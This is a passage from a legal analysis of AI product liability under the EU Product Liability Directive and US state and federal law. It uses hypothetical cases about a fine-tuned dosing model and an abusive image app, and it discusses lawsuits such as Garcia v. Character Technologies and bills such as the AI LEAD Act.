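The classmate still has a narrow claim if they suffer a psychological injury that a doctor certifies, such as depression that needs treatment. They do not have to be a customer, and the compensation is not reduced because the app's user committed the abuse. The classmate could argue that the app lacks the safety required by EU law, since the AI Act now bans apps of this kind. The app's provider would reply that the ban exists to protect dignity and privacy, so breaking it should not create a presumption of defect in a claim about mental health. The classmate has the stronger argument, because psychological harm is an obvious result of such images,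 but a court could reasonably disagree.

The classmate could not rely on the presumption for obvious malfunctions, because the app did what its customers pay for and the recitals limit other reasonably foreseeable uses to ones that could result from lawful behaviour.

Nobody else in the chain is a promising defendant. The hobbyist and the user both acted outside any commercial activity. The host did not sell anyone a product from a trader, and the developer can point to its licence and the later modification. If the app was on the market before 9 December 2026 and has not changed substantially since, the claim against its provider would fall under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. The classmate would do better under national privacy law or EU data protection law, both of which the Directive leaves intact.

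### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left to national law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

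National fault law therefore governs what the Product Liability Directive leaves out, including the clinic's negligence, the conduct of the hobbyist and the user, and careless non-commercial releases of open models. It also governs most claims for lost money, though discrimination and data protection have their own EU rules. Fault law differs between countries, and a claimant may have to prove carelessness without any special right to see the company's records.

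Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens want them, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

Neither argument quite addresses the gap in the law. From 9 December, an AI product that physically injures someone will be treated much like the charger, so rules are needed for other kinds of harm. Kokalari's answer overlooks that the AI Act does not compensate victims, however full its rules are. Van Sparrentak's stronger point is that a new law should cover testing and development, which product liability mostly misses because the company has not yet supplied anything. Incidents involving AI agents have made this more pressing,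 and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links them to renewed calls for legislation.

Bringing back the 2022 proposal would probably help the patient more than the classmate. Easier access to evidence could help the patient in a claim against the clinic. The classmate would have more trouble finding the user or the app's provider and making them pay than proving that they did wrong.

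## Liability in United States courts

The United States has no federal law like the EU's Product Liability Directive, so an injured person relies mainly on state law, much of which judges have developed case by case. A developer could therefore owe compensation in one state but not in another. Many courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, professors and lawyers.

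### The doctrines that divide liability

| Doctrine | Rule | Effect in an AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made it unsafe. Some states ask instead what safety an ordinary consumer would expect | Reaches whoever trained or fine-tuned the model badly |
| Failure to warn | The seller should have warned of a foreseeable risk, and a warning would have prevented the harm | Rewards a developer that publishes what it knows about its model's failures |
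| Negligence | The defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, did not take it, and so caused the harm | Reaches services and people who sell nothing |
| Component supplier rule (section 5 of the Third Restatement on products liability) | A supplier is liable if its part was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into a product and that made the product defective | Usually protects the maker of a sound, general-purpose part |
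| Substantial alteration | A maker is often not liable for a danger that someone else created by changing the product after sale | Favours the original developer over the modifier |
| Foreseeable misuse | A maker has to allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee | Weakens the defence that a licence banned the use |
| Intervening wrongdoing | Another person's crime can break the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have guarded against that very risk | Central to the image case |

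Even under "strict" liability for a defective design, many American courts require proof that the company could have used a safer one. The patient in the dosing case can point to an unusually good candidate, the original model, which was more cautious than the start-up's fine-tuned version. The start-up would reply that the original was worse at giving medication advice.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was injured by a moulding machine after his employer, a plastics company, cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change was. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a worker was injured by a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. The same court held that the manufacturer might still have had a duty to warn people about the danger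 of removing it.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is rather like fitting the guard on the grinder. Under New York's approach, an open-weight developer would have a good defence to a design claim but might still have to warn people about fine-tuning. The careful developer in the dosing case published such a warning. Courts in other states ask whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the alteration. That test is much worse for developers because it is now widely known that people fine-tune open models.

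### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied several of these doctrines to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about ten months. In February 2024 he died by suicide moments after his last exchange with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

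In May 2025 the court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, so product liability did not apply. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court treated the app as a product for claims based on design defects like these, but not for claims based on the "ideas or expressions" in it.

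That line is hard to draw for a language model, because its words result from design choices about data and training. If fine-tuning makes a model less cautious, the fault is in the design, but the patient sees it as a sentence with a wrong number.

Google had not made or distributed the app, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, where both founders had worked, and that the product could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. The court held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as a component supplier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes an unusual history in which the technology left Google with the founders, and Google later licensed it and rehired key engineers.

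The court rejected one version of the argument, saying that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. An open-weight developer would quote this passage, but it does not fit published weights well. Someone who reads about a technique and builds their own model has taken only an idea, whereas the start-up's product contains the developer's actual model. The developer has a better argument on participation, because it gave the start-up no tailored help and may never have heard of the company.

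Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. The court thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models could help show that it knew of the wrongdoing. On assistance, the court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court had refused to hold platforms liable for giving the terrorist group ISIS the same services as everyone else, because Google had adapted its services to one customer. A model that anyone can download looks much more like the services in *Taamneh*.

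No court decided whether Google or Character Technologies was liable. In January 2026 they agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had agreed "in principle" to settle several similar suits. *Garcia* is a trial court's ruling, so other courts can adopt its reasoning but are not bound by it.

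### The 2026 lawsuits

One tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. The largest group is in San Francisco, where one court handles many of the suits over ChatGPT together. The group had 12 cases in June, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, and the families say its design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

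The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on the consumer-expectations test for defective design, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because a parallel case in state court would not resolve all the claims. The ruling does not address whether OpenAI is liable.

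Two other suits resemble the dosing case. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI both trained the model and ran the product, so neither suit requires a court to divide liability between a developer and a modifier.

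The suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to the image case, because a user deliberately harmed other people. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In an earlier filing, it said it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be much weaker for the app's provider in the image case, because its customers pay for a model altered to make sexual images of real people.

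Social media cases may influence all of these suits. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The negligence verdict leaves open whether a platform is a product. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, describes another case against Meta in which a court distinguished harm caused by a platform's content from harm caused by its design. The Florida court had made much the same distinction in *Garcia*.

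### What legislators have done

California is the only government discussed below that has finished legislating. Its bill AB 316 passed in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and has been in force since 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The start-up therefore could not defend itself by arguing that its model became less cautious on its own.

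The statute creates no new claim, and defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. For example, the start-up can blame the clinic, and the original developer can blame the start-up.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *US S2937*. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and defects that make the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such defects would be strict and would cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

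A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it, would be liable as if it were the developer. A change counts as substantial only if it alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by such a change.

This definition fits open models poorly. A permissive licence authorises fine-tuning, so the start-up's change would probably not be a "substantial modification", and the original developer could not use that exemption. The start-up would still be liable as a developer, because it designs its own product. In the image case the licence forbade the change, but the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. Developers would find the exemption harder to use as a form of abuse became better known. That would give them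 a reason to take precautions, but it would also expose careful developers to liability.

If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would allow a court to hold the deployer liable in its place, and the deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. Contracts could not waive rights under the bill or unreasonably limit liability. If both contributed to the harm, each would be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. That phrase normally means that each owes the whole sum, so courts would have to work out what Congress meant.

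Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would lower the barriers that third parties face when they sue a developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft could affect California's rule, depending on its final wording.

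The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news site Transformer. As described, the bill fits the case of an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. It seems to fit the image case poorly, because the user intended the picture. The dosing case is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether recommending a dose is an "action" and whether a clinic's patient is a third party.

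### Defences for an open-weight developer

The suits against OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google concern chatbots that the defendants ran or allegedly helped to build and run. They don't test whether a developer is liable for someone else's fine-tuned version of a model it gave away. A developer sued over such a version would probably raise four defences.

A developer that gives its model away can argue that it is not strictly liable because it sold nothing. Strict liability traditionally applies to commercial sellers, but the Third Restatement also covers companies that distribute products commercially in other ways, and Florida applies strict liability to companies that lease products. The argument is weak for a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid service, but much stronger for a university. It is no defence to a negligence claim, which does not require a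 sale.

The developer could argue that it owed no duty to the classmate, who was a stranger. Their lack of dealings is not enough by itself to defeat the claim, since Florida's strict liability extends to foreseeable bystanders. Under Florida law, a duty can arise when a company creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. The Florida district court found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged such a duty because the defendants released the app to the public knowing its risks. An open-weight developer would say it cannot control what happens after a download, and the classmate would answer that it controlled the risk until it published the weights. The classmate's argument seems stronger for precautions the developer could have taken before release, and the developer's for anything that happened later.

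A developer could also argue that its model is speech. The court in *Garcia* let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. An open-weight developer could add that publishing weights is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are less obviously expressive, since almost nobody reads them. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the developer would have to show why free speech bars a claim about careless testing.

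Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that another party provided. This protection fits a host much better than a developer. A file that a hobbyist uploads to a host is someone else's content, but a model's output comes partly from the company that trained it, and Section 230 does not protect a party that helped to create the content. A developer whose model someone else altered has a somewhat better argument, because the modifier supplied the harmful ability. However, a developer that only published a file may not be running an online service.

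### The two cases under American law

| Claim | Fairly settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Patient against clinic | The clinic must provide reasonable medical care | How much checking that requires when staff use AI |
| Patient against start-up | The start-up must take reasonable care in designing and testing its product | Whether a wrong dose is a product defect or only bad information |
| Patient against original developer | A supplier is liable for harm from a defective component | Whether published weights are a component, and whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial alteration |
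| Classmate against user | Many states allow claims over sexual deepfakes | Whether making a picture is enough if the user never shares it, which varies by state |
| Classmate against app's provider | A user's wrongdoing does not excuse a company that should have guarded against it | Whether Section 230 or free speech protects generated pictures |
| Classmate against host | Section 230 generally covers other people's uploads | Whether that includes model files, and what changes if the host also runs the model |
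| Classmate against image developer | Aiding and abetting generally requires actual knowledge | Whether releasing the model created a duty to the classmate |

The start-up would probably cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had become seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools. Dosing software is more like a chart, because a nurse uses it to get a specific answer, not to read about medicine in general. A court that disagreed could still find the start-up negligent.

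Federal regulation could also block the patient's claim. If the product had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) would bar most state-law claims about its design. Many devices reach the market through a less demanding review that usually leaves such claims available.

What the patient recovers from the clinic if the start-up is bankrupt depends heavily on the state. Suppose the patient loses $60,000 in medical bills and earnings, a jury adds $40,000 for pain and suffering, and it puts 30% of the fault on the clinic:

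- **Florida:** each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the clinic owes $30,000.
- **California:** the clinic owes all of the $60,000 but only 30% of the $40,000, which makes $72,000.
- **AI LEAD Act:** the clinic could have to stand in for the start-up and pay the full $100,000.

The California result is closest to the idea that a clinic should bear some of the risk of choosing an uninsured supplier.

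In the image case, the classmate's injury may be purely emotional, and many states restrict negligence claims for such harm. Laws on sexual deepfakes are therefore probably a better basis for a claim than product liability. The federal rule that platforms must remove sexual images within 48 hours applies to copies of the picture but not to the altered model, which is a file of weights rather than an image.

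The AI LEAD Act would help the classmate more than the EU directive does. The Act's definition of harm includes injury to reputation and highly offensive emotional distress. The Act would treat the hobbyist as a developer even if they never earned anything. Since nobody can find the hobbyist, the app's provider could be liable in their place. The careful image developer would still have a reasonable defence, because the classmate would have to prove that the original model was defective when the developer released it, or that the developer had been careless.
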